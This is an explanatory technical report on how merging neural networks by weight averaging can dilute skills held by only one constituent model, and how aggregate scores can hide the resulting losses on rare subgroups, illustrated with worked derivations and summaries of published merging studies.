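# Hidden subgroup losses in merged neural networks: why averaging weights can hurt rare inputs, and how to check a merged model against its constituents

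## What is a merged model, and how can it get worse for a subgroup unnoticed?

Model merging combines several trained neural networks into one, without further training, by averaging or adding together the numbers that make up each network. It takes little computation and often works well. The merged model may score about as high as the original networks, and sometimes higher. But that score is an average over many test inputs, so it can stay level or even rise while the model becomes much worse on a small part of them, such as questions in one dialect, pictures of a rare animal or programs in an old computer language. Few researchers have measured such losses directly, so much of the evidence comes from related measurements on rare classes, difficult examples or whole tasks.

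### From base model to merged model

A neural network turns an input (a sentence, an image) into an output using adjustable numbers called weights. A large language model has billions of them. Training changes the weights step by step to reduce the loss, a measure of the network's error on its training data. Developers usually train in two stages. Pretraining on a very large, general dataset produces a base model with weights $\theta_0$. Fine-tuning then continues the training on a smaller, more specialised dataset and produces new weights $\theta_t$ for a task $t$. Fine-tuning changes the weights surprisingly little. *Language Models are Super Mario* (Yu et al., 2023) found that the changes in fine-tuned language models typically stay within 0.002.

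The networks that go into a merge are its constituents (papers also call them experts or ingredients). They must share an architecture, so that every weight in one has a counterpart in the others, and in practice they nearly always descend from the same base model. In their survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, Song and Zheng (2026) call this common starting point the single most important condition for success, because fine-tuning usually leaves the constituents in the same region of low loss, so networks with weights between theirs also work. Networks trained separately from random starting points generally lack this property, and their internal units need to be re-ordered before averaging makes sense.

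The simplest merge is uniform averaging. With $N$ constituents, each weight of the merged model is the mean of that weight over all of them:

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\theta_t$$

Weighted averaging lets some constituents count for more than others:

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \sum_{t=1}^{N}\alpha_t\theta_t, \qquad \sum_{t=1}^{N}\alpha_t = 1$$

Task arithmetic works with the changes that fine-tuning made. The task vector of a constituent is $\tau_t = \theta_t - \theta_0$, its weights minus those of the base model, and the merge adds the task vectors to the base model after multiplying them by a scaling factor $\lambda$:

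$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \theta_0 + \lambda\sum_{t=1}^{N}\tau_t$$

If $\lambda = 1/N$, the base weights cancel and task arithmetic is the same as uniform averaging. Suppose a weight is 0.500 in the base model, 0.502 in one constituent and 0.501 in another. Uniform averaging gives 0.5015, and so does task arithmetic with $\lambda = 0.5$. With $\lambda = 1$, task arithmetic gives 0.503, which is higher than either constituent's value.

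Two refinements, TIES and DARE, appear often in the literature. *TIES-MERGING* (Yadav, Tam and colleagues, 2023) introduced TIES, which keeps only the largest changes in each task vector (the top 20% in the standard recipe), picks one sign for each weight, and averages only the changes with that sign. DARE, from Yu and colleagues, sets a random share $p$ of each constituent's changes to zero and multiplies the rest by $1/(1-p)$, so at $p = 0.9$ the remaining changes grow tenfold. Another merging method then combines what is left.

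### Why people merge, and where

The obvious alternative to merging is a prediction ensemble, which runs all the constituents on every input and combines their outputs. Yang, Shen and colleagues (2024) point out in *Model Merging in LLMs, MLLMs, and Beyond* that an ensemble must store and run every constituent, whereas a merged model is a single network and takes only as much computation to run as one constituent. Merging also doesn't need the original training data, which helps when the data cannot leave the place where it is stored, or when someone has published a fine-tuned model but not the examples used to train it. The merging step takes so little computation that Yu and colleagues did it on ordinary processors, without any retraining.

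In *Git Re-Basin*, Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022) tested merging for cases where datasets cannot be pooled. They split CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in a hundred classes, into two halves. One half held 20% of the examples from the first fifty classes and 80% of those from the other fifty, and the other half held the reverse. They trained a network on each half, aligned the internal units of the two networks, and averaged the weights. On the combined data, the merged network had a lower test loss than either constituent but not a higher accuracy. It performed worse than both an ensemble of the two networks and a network trained on all the data. So a merged model can improve on its constituents by one overall measure but not by another.

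Cohere's technical report *Command A* (2025) describes in detail how the company used merging to build a 111-billion-parameter language model for business customers. Cohere started with one general instruction-following model and fine-tuned it into six experts, one each for code, safety, mathematics, multilingual use, long documents, and answering questions from retrieved documents. It averaged the six into a single model, trained six new experts from that model with reinforcement learning (in which a model learns from scores or preferences on answers), and averaged those too. A last round of training, which Cohere calls polishing, adjusted the style of the answers and repaired damage from the merges.

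Cohere merged models so that separate teams could work at the same time, each with its own data and training settings, and so that it could rebalance the finished model by changing the averaging weights instead of retraining. It settled on plain weighted averaging after task vectors and a more complicated form of interpolation brought no significant gain. Its staff searched for the weights by hand, raising the weight of an expert model whose domain was lagging and then trying small variations around the current best merge. Since the weights must sum to one, raising one expert's weight lowers at least one other, and Cohere found the damage to the other domains much less predictable than the gain in the favoured one.

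About 500 evaluation metrics informed the final model, whereas research papers often use only one or a handful. Running the evaluations was slower and more expensive than merging. Even with this many metrics, the search can't protect a group of inputs that has no score of its own, because that group has almost no influence on the choice of averaging weights.

### Seeds, checkpoints and specialists

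"Merging" covers several operations that carry different risks for a rare group. Seed merging averages the final models from repeated runs of one training recipe, which differ only in random choices such as data order. Checkpoint merging averages snapshots from different moments of a single run, which smooths out some of the training noise. Specialist merging, which Cohere calls expert merging, combines models that developers trained on different data for different purposes. Yang and colleagues sort the theory of merging similarly, by whether the constituents come from one training run, several runs on the same data, or runs on different data or tasks.

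The effect of merging on a subgroup depends on which constituent models were trained on examples of it. Models trained with the same recipe but different random seeds all had access to the same few examples of a rare group, so each had some chance to learn it. Among six specialist models, perhaps only one was trained on any such examples. Evidence that averaging across seeds doesn't harm rare inputs is therefore weak evidence about averaging specialists.

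In a real pipeline, the models being averaged may themselves be averages. Cohere's code team averaged its best two or three seeds, and the result fed into the merge of the six experts. The multilingual team also averaged seeds, which helped slightly after supervised fine-tuning but not after the later preference training. An average of averages is a weighted average of the original models, in which each model's share is the product of its shares at each step. If three seeds were averaged equally into one expert, and six experts were then averaged equally, each of those seeds would have a 1/18 share in the merged model.

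### How the overall score can rise while a subgroup's score halves

In this report, a subgroup is any part of the inputs that someone can define, such as a dialect, a rare class of image, a type of question, or the patients of one hospital. An aggregate metric is a single score averaged over all test inputs or over several tasks. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy on any subgroup in a given list.

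If the subgroups do not overlap and together cover all the inputs, overall accuracy is the sum of each group's share times its accuracy:

$$A = \sum_g p_g a_g$$

Suppose a subgroup makes up 2% of the inputs. One constituent gets 80% of that subgroup right and 90% of everything else, so its overall accuracy is 0.02 × 80 + 0.98 × 90 = 89.8%. After a merge, accuracy on the subgroup falls to 40%, while accuracy on the rest rises to 91.5%. Overall accuracy is then 0.02 × 40 + 0.98 × 91.5, or about 90.5%, so the merged model is better by the usual measure even though its accuracy on the subgroup has halved.

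Suppose a test of 10,000 inputs includes 200 from the subgroup. The constituent answers 160 of those 200 correctly, but the merged model answers only 80. On the other 9,800 inputs, the merged model gets 147 more right than the constituent did, so its total score rises by 67 despite the subgroup's loss. Worst-group accuracy would reveal the loss by falling from 80% to 40%, but only if the subgroup is one of the groups being measured. Even then, it can miss losses in groups that aren't the worst. If one group stays at 70%, another can fall from 95% to 75% without changing the worst-group figure.

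A small gain on other inputs can hide a large loss in a small subgroup. By the same formula, the change in overall accuracy is the sum of each group's share times its change in accuracy, so a fall of 40 points in a 2% subgroup lowers overall accuracy by 0.8 points. A gain of just over 0.8 points on the remaining inputs would offset that. Even if the merged model got every input in the subgroup wrong, a gain of about 1.6 points elsewhere would be enough.

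This arithmetic applies whenever one model replaces another, but in merging, people often use the aggregate score to choose the merge. Song and Zheng describe a popular procedure, the greedy soup, which goes through the candidate constituents one by one and adds each to the average only if doing so improves performance on held-out validation data. If the criterion is accuracy, the procedure would accept the merge in the example above because accuracy rises from 89.8% to 90.5%, and it would therefore favor the model that does worse on the subgroup.

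Cohere's code results are a published example of such a difference. The table below gives the percentage of problems that Cohere's code expert and the finished Command A each solve at the first attempt. HumanEval and MBPP+ are sets of short programming problems. Cohere made its own version of HumanEval in COBOL, an old language that many business systems still run on.

| Test | Code expert | Command A |
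|---|---|---|
| MBPP+ (Python) | 87.0 | 86.2 |
| HumanEval, Python | 86.6 | 85.4 |
| HumanEval, C++ | 76.8 | 81.1 |
| HumanEval, Rust | 74.4 | 73.2 |
| HumanEval, Java | 76.2 | 86.0 |
| HumanEval, JavaScript | 79.9 | 64.6 |
| HumanEval, Go | 71.3 | 72.0 |
| HumanEval, COBOL | 29.8 | 25.3 |
| HumanEval, COBOL translated to Python | 64.6 | 55.7 |

Cohere reports a HumanEval average over several languages of 77.5 for the expert and 76.2 for Command A, although the six scores in Command A's row average about 77.1. Either way, the average barely changes, but it combines a drop of 15 points in JavaScript with a gain of almost 10 in Java. It also leaves out COBOL, where the score for translation to Python fell by nearly 9 points. Cohere published the separate scores, but someone who read only the average would miss these changes.

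These numbers call for some caution as evidence about merging. The finished model was polished after the last merge, so the comparison mixes the effects of merging and polishing. The test sets are also small. HumanEval has 164 problems, so 9 points is about fifteen programs. The JavaScript drop does not recur on Less Basic Python Problems, where the finished model scores 58.2 in JavaScript and the expert scores 54.3, so it looks more like a quirk of one test than a general loss of JavaScript ability. The COBOL results are more consistent because both scores fell, but the two tests use the same underlying problems.

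### Further layers of averaging

Papers on merging usually cover several tasks, so they often average scores over tasks as well as inputs. The main results of Yadav and colleagues give each merging method a single score for each base network. On T5-large, a language network, the separately fine-tuned constituents average 88.8, uniform averaging 59.6 and TIES 76.9. These scores are a fair way to rank methods, which is their purpose, but they don't show how losses are distributed. The 12-point gap between the constituents and TIES could mean that every task lost about 12 points, or that most tasks lost little and one or two lost far more. Losses in a subgroup within a task are even harder to see. If a score averages eight tasks equally, a subgroup with 2% of one task's inputs has a weight of 0.25%, so a 40-point fall in that subgroup lowers the score by only 0.1, a difference few readers would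 investigate.

Averaging over seeds can also hide a subgroup loss. Researchers often repeat an experiment with several random seeds and report the mean score, which is good practice for comparing methods because a single run may be lucky. (This averages scores, unlike seed merging, which averages weights.) Suppose that four of five repeated merges keep 80% accuracy on a subgroup and the fifth falls to 40%. The mean is 72%, but none of the five models has that accuracy, and a user would deploy only one of them. If the paper gives only overall accuracy, even the spread between seeds will not help much, because the fall from 80% to 40% shifts the fifth merge's overall score by less than a point.

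Researchers also often report normalised accuracy, which is the merged model's accuracy on a task divided by the accuracy of the constituent trained for that task. They usually then average these ratios over the tasks. Dividing by the constituent's accuracy makes tasks of different difficulty comparable, since a score of 60% may be excellent on one task and poor on another. Cohere reports a similar measure, with an average drop of only 1.8% from expert to merged model. The great majority of metrics were within 2.5% of the best expert's score, and code was the least well preserved domain.

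The ratio can hide a subgroup loss, just as the accuracy it is computed from can. In the worked example, the merged model's normalised accuracy is about 100.7%, which suggests that nothing was lost, but the ratio on the subgroup alone is 50%. Averaging over tasks can also hide losses, because ratios above 100% offset ratios below it. Yu and colleagues report that a merge of an instruction-following model and a code model beat the code model by 19.57% on MBPP, the set of Python problems from which MBPP+ derives. That is a normalised score of about 120%, so the average over two tasks would be 100% even if the score on the other task had fallen to 80%. Ratios that high are easiest to reach when the constituent in the denominator is weak.

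### The questions in the *Git Re-Basin* ethics statement

Some developers of merging methods saw the problem early. In the ethics statement of their 2022 paper, Ainsworth and colleagues ask whether merged models inherit the biases of their input models, and whether merging causes rare examples to be forgotten. They also ask whether someone could "gerrymander" part of a dataset by scattering its examples over many separate shards. A group large enough to matter in the pooled data could then be a negligible minority in every constituent's training data, so training would put little pressure on any single constituent to learn it.

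Their own experiment on a split CIFAR-100 does not answer these questions, because they compared models by loss, accuracy and calibration (how well a model's confidence matches how often it is right) over the combined data. They recommend that anyone who deploys a model merged by any method audit it thoroughly, and check in particular whether it represents the whole data distribution.

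## Why does averaging weaken what only one constituent has learned?

If only one constituent has learned something, averaging shrinks the weights that hold it, because the other constituents add nothing to that part of the mean. Anything all the constituents share keeps its full size. The merged model can then give the wrong answer on an input that depends on what only one constituent learned, even if no other constituent learned anything that contradicts it.

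### Dilution in a linear model

The effect appears even in a model as simple as a linear scorer, which multiplies each feature of the input by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose the scorer labels a film review "positive" if the total is above zero and "negative" if it is below. Some reviews use a dialect word as high praise. One constituent was trained on data that included the dialect, and it gives the word a weight of $r$. The other $K-1$ constituents had no examples of the word in their training data and give it a weight of zero. For the rest of the review, all $K$ constituents compute the same mildly negative total, $-b$.

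The constituent trained on the dialect gives the review a score of $r-b$. In the uniform average, the word's weight is the mean of one $r$ and $K-1$ zeros, while the mean of $K$ copies of $b$ is still $b$:

$$s_{\text{merged}} = \frac{r}{K} - b$$

The answer therefore stays correct only if $r/K$ exceeds $b$. With $r=3$ and $b=1$, the score is +2 for the constituent alone, +0.5 in a merge of two, 0 in a merge of three (a tie) and −0.25 in a merge of four. Adding the second model removes three quarters of the margin but doesn't change accuracy on these reviews. Reviews without the word keep the same scores in every merge.

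The merged model's score depends on the fraction of constituents that have learned the word. If $m$ of the $K$ constituents gave it the same weight, the score would be $mr/K - b$. If four of six seeds had learned it, the merged model would score +1 and be right, but with one specialist among six it would score −0.5.

Task arithmetic with a larger scaling factor can help, depending on where the opposing term $b$ comes from. If $b$ is already in the base model's weights, $\lambda = 1$ adds all of $r$ and restores the score of +2. But if every constituent learned $b$ during fine-tuning, the merge adds $K$ copies of it, and the score becomes $\lambda(r - Kb)$, which has the same sign as the averaged score for any positive $\lambda$.

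A prediction ensemble that averages the constituents' scores would do no better here. One constituent outputs $r-b$ and the other $K-1$ output $-b$, so the mean is again $r/K-b$. In a linear model, dilution comes from counting every constituent equally, whether one averages the weights or the outputs.

### Two weights in a row

Depth changes this. In a network with layers, a signal passes through several weights in turn, and each multiplies it. Suppose one weight $u$ detects the dialect word and a second weight $v$ passes the detection on to the answer, so that $uv=r$. If the other constituents have zero for both, averaging divides each by $K$, and the signal becomes

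$$\frac{u}{K}\cdot\frac{v}{K} = \frac{r}{K^2}$$

Averaging the weights of four constituents leaves a sixteenth of the signal. A prediction ensemble keeps a quarter, because it runs each constituent separately and averages only the outputs. The table gives the net score for $r=3$ and $b=1$, assuming the constituents share all the weights that produce $b$.

| Constituents | Prediction ensemble | Averaged weights, two in a row |
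|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2 | +2 |
| 2 | +0.5 | −0.25 |
| 3 | 0 | −0.67 |
| 4 | −0.25 | −0.81 |

A merge of two models now misclassifies the review, although their ensemble gets it right. The signal shrinks this much only if the other constituents lack both weights. If the base model already has a general-purpose unit for praise, and fine-tuning only connected the new word to it, then every constituent has $v$ and the signal falls only to $r/K$.

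Lin, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *Spurious Feature Diversification Improves Out-of-distribution Generalization*, analyse a model of this kind, in which one part selects features and another classifies them. When they average two such models, a feature that only one of them uses gets a quarter of its original weight, compared with half in an ensemble of outputs. A feature that both use keeps its full weight in both cases. If the two models have no features in common, the ensemble and the averaged model give the same predictions, because all the scores shrink in proportion and the largest stays the largest. So the shrinking does harm only when something else doesn't shrink, such as the $b$ that all the constituents share.

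There is a practical case where two weights in a row really do get averaged separately. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a cheap and popular way to fine-tune large models, leaves a weight matrix $W$ frozen and trains two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, whose product $BA$ it adds to $W$. In federated learning, many "clients" such as hospitals or phones train on their own private data and send only weights to a server, and some systems then average all the $B$ matrices and all the $A$ matrices before multiplying. Gupta, Shanker and Sethi (2026), in *Amortizing Federated Adaptation*, prove that this scales a client's own update by the square of its share in the average. With four equal clients, the multiplication yields sixteen products, each with a weight of 1/16, and a client's own $BA$ is one of them. Twelve of the others pair one client's $B$ with another's $A$, a combination that nobody trained.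 (Had all four clients learned the same matrices, the sixteen products would be identical and add up to the full update.)

*Selective Aggregation for Low-Rank Adaptation in Federated Learning* (2024) gives the same expansion. In merging experiments, *Decouple and Orthogonalize* (2025) found that combining the two matrices separately typically lowered average performance by over 10%, compared with multiplying them before merging. This is probably due more to the mismatched pairs than to the shrinking, since the formula includes an overall scale that can offset shrinking. Multiplying each client's $B$ and $A$ before averaging brings the share back to $1/K$.

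### How much of this applies to fine-tuned networks?

Most merges of whole networks are probably closer to $1/K$ than to $1/K^2$. Fine-tuning seldom builds a path from nothing. It usually makes small changes, $\delta_u$ and $\delta_v$, to weights $u$ and $v$ that the base model already has, and the product then changes by

$$(u+\delta_u)(v+\delta_v) - uv = u\,\delta_v + v\,\delta_u + \delta_u\delta_v$$

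If one of four constituents made these changes, averaging reduces the terms $u\,\delta_v$ and $v\,\delta_u$ to a quarter of their size, and $\delta_u\delta_v$ to a sixteenth. With $u=v=1$ and changes of 0.1, about 24% of the total effect remains. It falls to a sixteenth only if $u$ and $v$ were both zero in the base model.

Measurements on real networks support this. *On the Emergence of Cross-Task Linearity in Pretraining-Finetuning Paradigm* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compared the internal features of an averaged model with the average of its constituents' features, layer by layer. For image and text models fine-tuned from one checkpoint on different tasks, the two were nearly equal in direction and length. The accuracy of averaged ImageNet models also tracked that of ensembles of the same models. A merged model therefore often approximates an ensemble with less compute, and like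 an ensemble it dilutes the contribution of each of its $K$ constituents to $1/K$.

But the approximation may be worse for rare inputs. Zhou and colleagues averaged feature similarities over whole datasets, and their error bars cover only the middle half of the inputs, so a subgroup making up 2% of the inputs could behave quite differently without showing up in these results. A rare skill is also more likely than a common one to need a path that the base model lacks.

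### *Fuse to Forget*: planted shortcuts

Testing dilution directly requires knowing what each constituent has learned that the others haven't. In *Fuse to Forget*, Zaman, Choshen and Srivastava (2023) ensured this by planting that knowledge themselves. They call knowledge shared if all the constituents score well on a dataset built to test for it, and unshared if only one does. They predicted that averaging would preserve shared knowledge but tend to lose unshared knowledge.

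They trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, on SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews labelled positive or negative. They inserted made-up marker words into about a sixth of the training sentences and labelled those sentences by a rule about the markers. In the simplest rule, one marker means negative and another means positive. Another rule depends on which of two markers comes first, and a third depends on which marker appears together with a special context marker. The rule overrides the meaning of the sentence, so a review that calls a film excruciatingly unfunny can carry the label "positive". They trained each model until it got more than 95% of the marked sentences right, then tested its use of the marker rule on marked sentences and its sentiment classification on the original ones.

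This is close to the situation in the derivation. On roughly half the marked sentences, the text suggests the wrong label, so the shortcut has to outweigh the ordinary reading of the sentence, which every constituent has learned. A model that has lost the shortcut will rely on that ordinary reading and score about 50% on the marked sentences.

When Zaman and colleagues gradually interpolated between the weights of two models with different shortcuts, accuracy on ordinary sentiment stayed high and sometimes exceeded that of both models, but both shortcuts had faded by the midpoint. They then trained two models that shared one shortcut and each had another of its own. At the midpoint, the shared shortcut weakened only slightly, while the separate ones were mostly lost. This is their most informative comparison because it shows that a planted shortcut can survive averaging when both constituents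 have it, so fragility alone doesn't explain the losses.

Averaging six models, each with its own shortcut, reduced all the shortcuts to about chance level. On ordinary reviews, the merged model did slightly but significantly better than the models it came from. Joint fine-tuning on the pooled data kept most of the shortcuts, so averaging removed them even though one network had the capacity for them.

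One of the pairs complicates the definition of shared knowledge. Any sentence that follows the context-marker rule also follows the simplest rule, so models trained on either rule score almost perfectly on such sentences. Accuracy on them still dropped at a point along the line between the two models, where Zaman and colleagues think the merged model switched from one rule to the other. Two constituents can evidently get the same inputs right for different reasons, so their average may do badly on a subgroup even if both do equally well on it.

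To see why shared knowledge survives, the researchers estimated how strongly each model's output depends on each of its weights (the weight's Fisher information), then measured how far the important weights of two models overlap, on a scale from 0 to 1. For the sentiment task, the overlap was 0.81 in one pair and 0.77 in another, and for the unshared shortcuts it was 0.69 and 0.68. They conclude that distinct sets of weights handle unshared knowledge, but the figures support only a weaker version of that claim, since the weights used for different shortcuts still overlap a good deal. The measure also ignores signs, so it can't show whether averaging shrinks an update because the other models' updates are zero or because they point the opposite way.

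### Social bias and memorised text

Zaman and colleagues also tested merging on less artificial data. They trained two BERT models to classify tweets, one on data where 80% of the positive examples came from men and 80% of the negative ones from women, and the other with the same imbalance between young and old authors. They measured bias mainly as the gap between two groups in how often the model correctly recognised examples of a class. Merging cut the age gap from 0.088 to 0.028, the 68% reduction that the paper highlights, and the gender gap from 0.081 to 0.043. Accuracy fell by about half a point. Joint fine-tuning reduced gender bias more than merging did, but age bias less, and had the highest accuracy.

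The two reductions come from separate merges, and Zaman and colleagues chose the averaging weights in each to minimise the bias in question. In the merge that reduced age bias, the age-biased model had a 30% share and about 32% of the gap remained. In the merge that reduced gender bias, the gender-biased model had a 60% share and 53% of the gap remained. This is roughly what dilution predicts, though with only two data points the match may be luck. Losing the bias was desirable here, but the same dilution would apply to useful knowledge that only one model had learned.

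Their experiment on memorised text is a better test because it varies the number of constituents. They fine-tuned copies of GPT-2, an early language model, on 3,000 news articles each, with 1,000 of them shared by all copies. They then compared the likelihood each model assigned to the articles with the likelihood assigned by the original GPT-2, using a ratio where 1 means no memorisation and lower values mean more. The unmerged models scored about 0.22 on their own articles. On articles that only one constituent had trained on, the ratio was 0.49 in a merge of two, 0.66 in a merge of three and 0.76 in a merge of four. On the shared articles, it stayed between 0.23 and 0.24.

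The logarithms of these ratios approximate differences in loss, which can be compared with the theory. A merge of two models kept about 47% of a single model's advantage on its own articles, a merge of three kept 28%, and a merge of four kept 18%. These figures are slightly below $1/K$ (50%, 33% and 25%) and far above $1/K^2$ (25%, 11% and 6%), as expected for models fine-tuned from one checkpoint. But the merged models predicted new articles better than their constituents did, so a general test would have shown only an improvement.

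### The same pattern in images

Hess, van de Ven and Tuytelaars (2025), in *Forgetting of Task-Specific Knowledge in Model Merging-Based Continual Learning*, applied the idea to images. They studied continual learning, in which a model learns tasks one after another without forgetting the earlier ones. They pretrained a small image network on CIFAR-100, then fine-tuned one copy on pictures with a coloured patch in one corner and another copy on pictures with a patch of noise in the opposite corner. The colour or noise pattern indicated the correct class. Each patch appeared on only half the training images, so that the models would keep using the rest of the picture as well.

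The colour-trained model got 98.6% right on images with the coloured patch. The noise-trained model, which had never trained with that patch, got 59.4%, and the uniform average of the two models got 65.0%. The average therefore retained only about 14% of the colour model's gain. When both constituents had trained on the coloured patch, their average scored 96.7%. On images without patches, the constituents and the merge all scored about 61%, so the standard CIFAR-100 test would not have revealed the loss.

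Retention did not fall in proportion to the colour model's share of the average. It was 94% at a 90% share, 50% at a 70% share, and 14% at equal shares. Accuracy follows this pattern even if the signal shrinks smoothly, because the model's answer for an image changes only when the patch stops outweighing the other evidence. The results would also fit a signal that shrinks faster than the share, and accuracy alone isn't enough to distinguish the two.

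Hess and colleagues found that training history also matters. When they trained one model on the coloured patch and then on the noise patch, the average of its earlier and later weights scored 79.7% on the coloured patch. The later model alone scored 65.0%, having already lost most of the colour skill. They argue that forgetting in merges has drawbacks as well as benefits, because in continual learning one often wants to keep the knowledge unique to an earlier task.

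### From planted shortcuts to useful skills

The marker words and coloured patches aren't subgroups in the sense used here, and losing them does no harm. But the arithmetic of averaging is the same whether or not a skill is useful, so a valuable skill that only one constituent has should weaken for the same reason. It is harder to predict from these examples how much the skill would weaken and whether the merged model's answers would change.

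In some ways, a useful skill should survive averaging better than a planted shortcut. A made-up marker means nothing to the base model, whereas a question in a dialect shares most of its words and grammar with questions that every constituent can answer, so averaging dilutes only the part of the skill that isn't shared. In the sentiment experiments, ordinary reading also contradicts the shortcut about half the time. With a useful skill, ordinary reading more often supports the right answer, which makes $b$ small or even negative. But a useful skill may also be learned less reliably. The planted cues were simple and appeared in a sixth of the sentences and half of the pictures, so the models learned them very reliably. A real subgroup may supply only a handful of examples, which would make $r$ smaller, so less dilution would be enough to change the answer.

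The closest evidence on useful skills concerns whole tasks. In *FlexOlmo*, Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025) took a language model with 7 billion parameters, trained on public web text, and trained three copies further, one each on mathematics, code and educational text. They averaged the weights of all four models as a baseline for their own method. On mathematics, the public model scored 8.1, the maths specialist 50.4 and the average 17.5, so the average kept about 22% of the specialist's gain over the public model. On code, the public model scored 1.0, the code specialist 22.4 and the average 8.2, so it kept about 34%. If scores followed the signal exactly, the average of four models would keep about a quarter of one specialist's gain, but they follow it only loosely. The maths specialist also scored 18.1 on code, so the average may have kept more of the gain there because the specialists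 partly shared that skill.

The merged model averaged 39.6 across all the tasks, up from 36.9 for the public model, and it beat all four constituents on a group of general multiple-choice tests. A prediction ensemble kept nearly all of the code skill (22.3) but scored only 21.2 on mathematics. Because the ensemble reweighted the models for every input, its advantage in code doesn't show how an equally weighted ensemble would have performed.

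Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues (2026) report a sharper loss in *Train Separately, Merge Together*. They trained separate specialists from a general chat model in mathematics, code, safety and tool use (writing structured calls to outside software). Averaging the specialists' weights raised the overall score from the initial model's 31.3 to 36.9, with gains in mathematics, code and safety. But the tool-use score fell from 25.3 to 19.7, even though one specialist had been trained on it. Joint fine-tuning on all the data reached 45.3, so a model could learn the skill from that data.

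That score of 19.7 may well mean the merged model can't use tools at all. In another merge, Morrison and colleagues averaged specialists that had also gone through a long extra stage of training on large collections of text, and the merged model scored only 0.3 in mathematics and 0.4 in code. It also scored 19.7 on tool use, so this appears to be what a model scores without the skill. Dilution can't explain a score below the initial model's, because averaging in specialists with zero updates would only pull the merge back towards the initial model. The other specialists' updates must have damaged the ability, perhaps by opposing the tool-use updates. A function call that is almost right still fails, which would also make tool use more sensitive than most skills to weakened updates.

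However, merging doesn't always lose an unshared skill. Cohere describes merging a specialist with its base model, which lacks the specialist's new skill. Such a merge can recover much of what the specialist had forgotten and still keep the new skill. This corresponds to the two-model merge in the linear example, where the score falls from +2 to +0.5 but the answer stays right. Whether a real skill has that much margin depends on both the update that fine-tuning produced and that update's share of the average.

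## What happens when constituents solve the same task in conflicting ways?

Averaging can also damage skills that every constituent has. In the linear scorer, the merged score is the mean of the constituents' scores, so if all of them rate a review correctly, the merged model does too. But the average of two multilayer networks can get an input wrong even when both networks get it right. This may happen because the two networks changed the same weight in opposite directions, stored the same function in different neurons, or learned different rules that disagree only on rare inputs.

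### Opposed updates to one weight

Suppose fine-tuning changes a weight by +0.3 in two constituents and by −0.4 in a third. Uniform averaging changes it by (0.3 + 0.3 − 0.4)/3, or about +0.07. If the weight had not changed in the third constituent, the average change would have been +0.2, so the opposing change shrinks the first two constituents' update much more than dilution alone would. The third constituent is affected even more, because averaging moves the weight slightly in the opposite direction to its update.

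TIES deals with this by holding an election for each weight. After trimming the small changes, it adds up what remains and takes the sign of the total, which here is +0.2, so plus wins. It then averages only the changes with the winning sign:

$$\tau_{\text{merged}} = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{t \in A}\tau_t, \qquad A = \{\,t : \tau_t \text{ has the elected sign}\,\}$$

The result is +0.3, the change the first two constituents learned. TIES discards the third constituent's change of −0.4, so the merged weight is 0.7 away from that constituent's value, compared with 0.47 under plain averaging. If the −0.4 mattered for a rare group, TIES is worse for that group than plain averaging.

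The election picks the sign with the larger total magnitude, not the one shared by more models. With changes of +0.1, +0.1 and −0.4, the negative sign wins and the merged change is −0.4, so one specialist with a large update can override two others. But a constituent that learned a rare skill from a handful of examples may have made only small changes, which could then lose the election or be trimmed before it.

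TIES also reduces dilution, because its mean ignores the changes that it trimmed to zero. If only one of three constituents has a large change, say +0.3, the merge keeps all of it, whereas uniform averaging would leave +0.1. Yadav and colleagues removed the steps of their method one at a time to measure their effect. In a merge of eleven lightly fine-tuned language models, the average score fell from 70.7 to 69.6 without the election, and to 67.5 when the mean counted the trimmed zeros. On T5-base, a smaller relative of T5-large, the same two changes lowered the score from 74.5 to 73.1 and 72.6. Dilution seems to have done more damage than sign conflict in both cases.

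Sign conflicts are common. They occur even between two models that learned the same task, and they become more frequent as more models are merged. Many are harmless. Yadav and colleagues randomly flipped the signs of a constituent's changes to test how much they matter. Performance dropped steadily as they flipped a greater share of the largest 20% or 30% of changes, but flipping the smaller changes had little effect.

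To test how much a better election could help, they also fine-tuned one model jointly on all eleven tasks and used the signs of its weight changes in place of the election results. The merged model's average rose from 66.4 to 72.0, close to the joint model's 73.1 and slightly above the separate constituents' 71.4. Much of the loss therefore came from choosing the wrong signs. Anyone who can train the joint model has no need to merge, so this isn't a practical remedy.

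Resolving sign conflicts doesn't always help, even on average. On T5-base, with fixed settings and no validation data, TIES scored 69.7, while task arithmetic, which ignores sign conflicts, scored 73.2. Both scores are averages over whole tasks, so they don't show which inputs depended on the discarded changes.

### The same function in different neurons

A neuron is a unit that adds up its weighted inputs and passes on the result. Many networks use the function relu, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Suppose model A has two neurons and computes

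$$f(x_1, x_2) = \text{relu}(x_1) - \text{relu}(x_2)$$

Model B computes the same function with the neurons swapped. The table shows each neuron's input and the weight on its output.

| Model | Neuron 1 receives | Weight of neuron 1 | Neuron 2 receives | Weight of neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $x_1$ | +1 | $x_2$ | −1 |
| B | $x_2$ | −1 | $x_1$ | +1 |
| Average | $(x_1+x_2)/2$ | 0 | $(x_1+x_2)/2$ | 0 |

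For $x_1 = 3$ and $x_2 = 1$, both models output 2, and so does a prediction ensemble of the two. The averaged model outputs zero, as it does for every other input. If we swap B's neurons back before averaging, the two models become identical, so averaging them changes nothing.

Suppose these two neurons are part of a much larger network, and $x_1$ and $x_2$ are positive only when a question contains a certain dialect. On all other questions, the two neurons output zero in A, B and the average, so the merge changes nothing. On the dialect questions, the merged model loses everything the two neurons contributed, although both constituents had the skill. If dialect questions make up 2% of the test, overall accuracy can't fall by more than two percentage points.

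Ainsworth and colleagues developed *Git Re-Basin* to undo such swaps. Reordering the neurons in a layer leaves a network's output unchanged as long as the next layer's weights are reordered to match. ResNet50, a common image network, has about $10^{55109}$ equivalent orderings. Their algorithms pair each neuron in one model with a similar neuron in the other by comparing either weights or activations (the neurons' outputs on training data). Matching by weights takes a few seconds to a few minutes.

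Matching neurons by their activations may be less reliable for rare inputs. The algorithm picks the pairing with the greatest total similarity over all the training data. A neuron that is active on 2% of the inputs adds little to that total, so there is less evidence for pairing it correctly, and a wrong pairing barely changes the total.

When models are fine-tuned from the same base, most neurons keep the roles they had in the base model, so wholesale swaps are unlikely. But if the base model has no neurons for a new skill, two constituents could develop it in different places.

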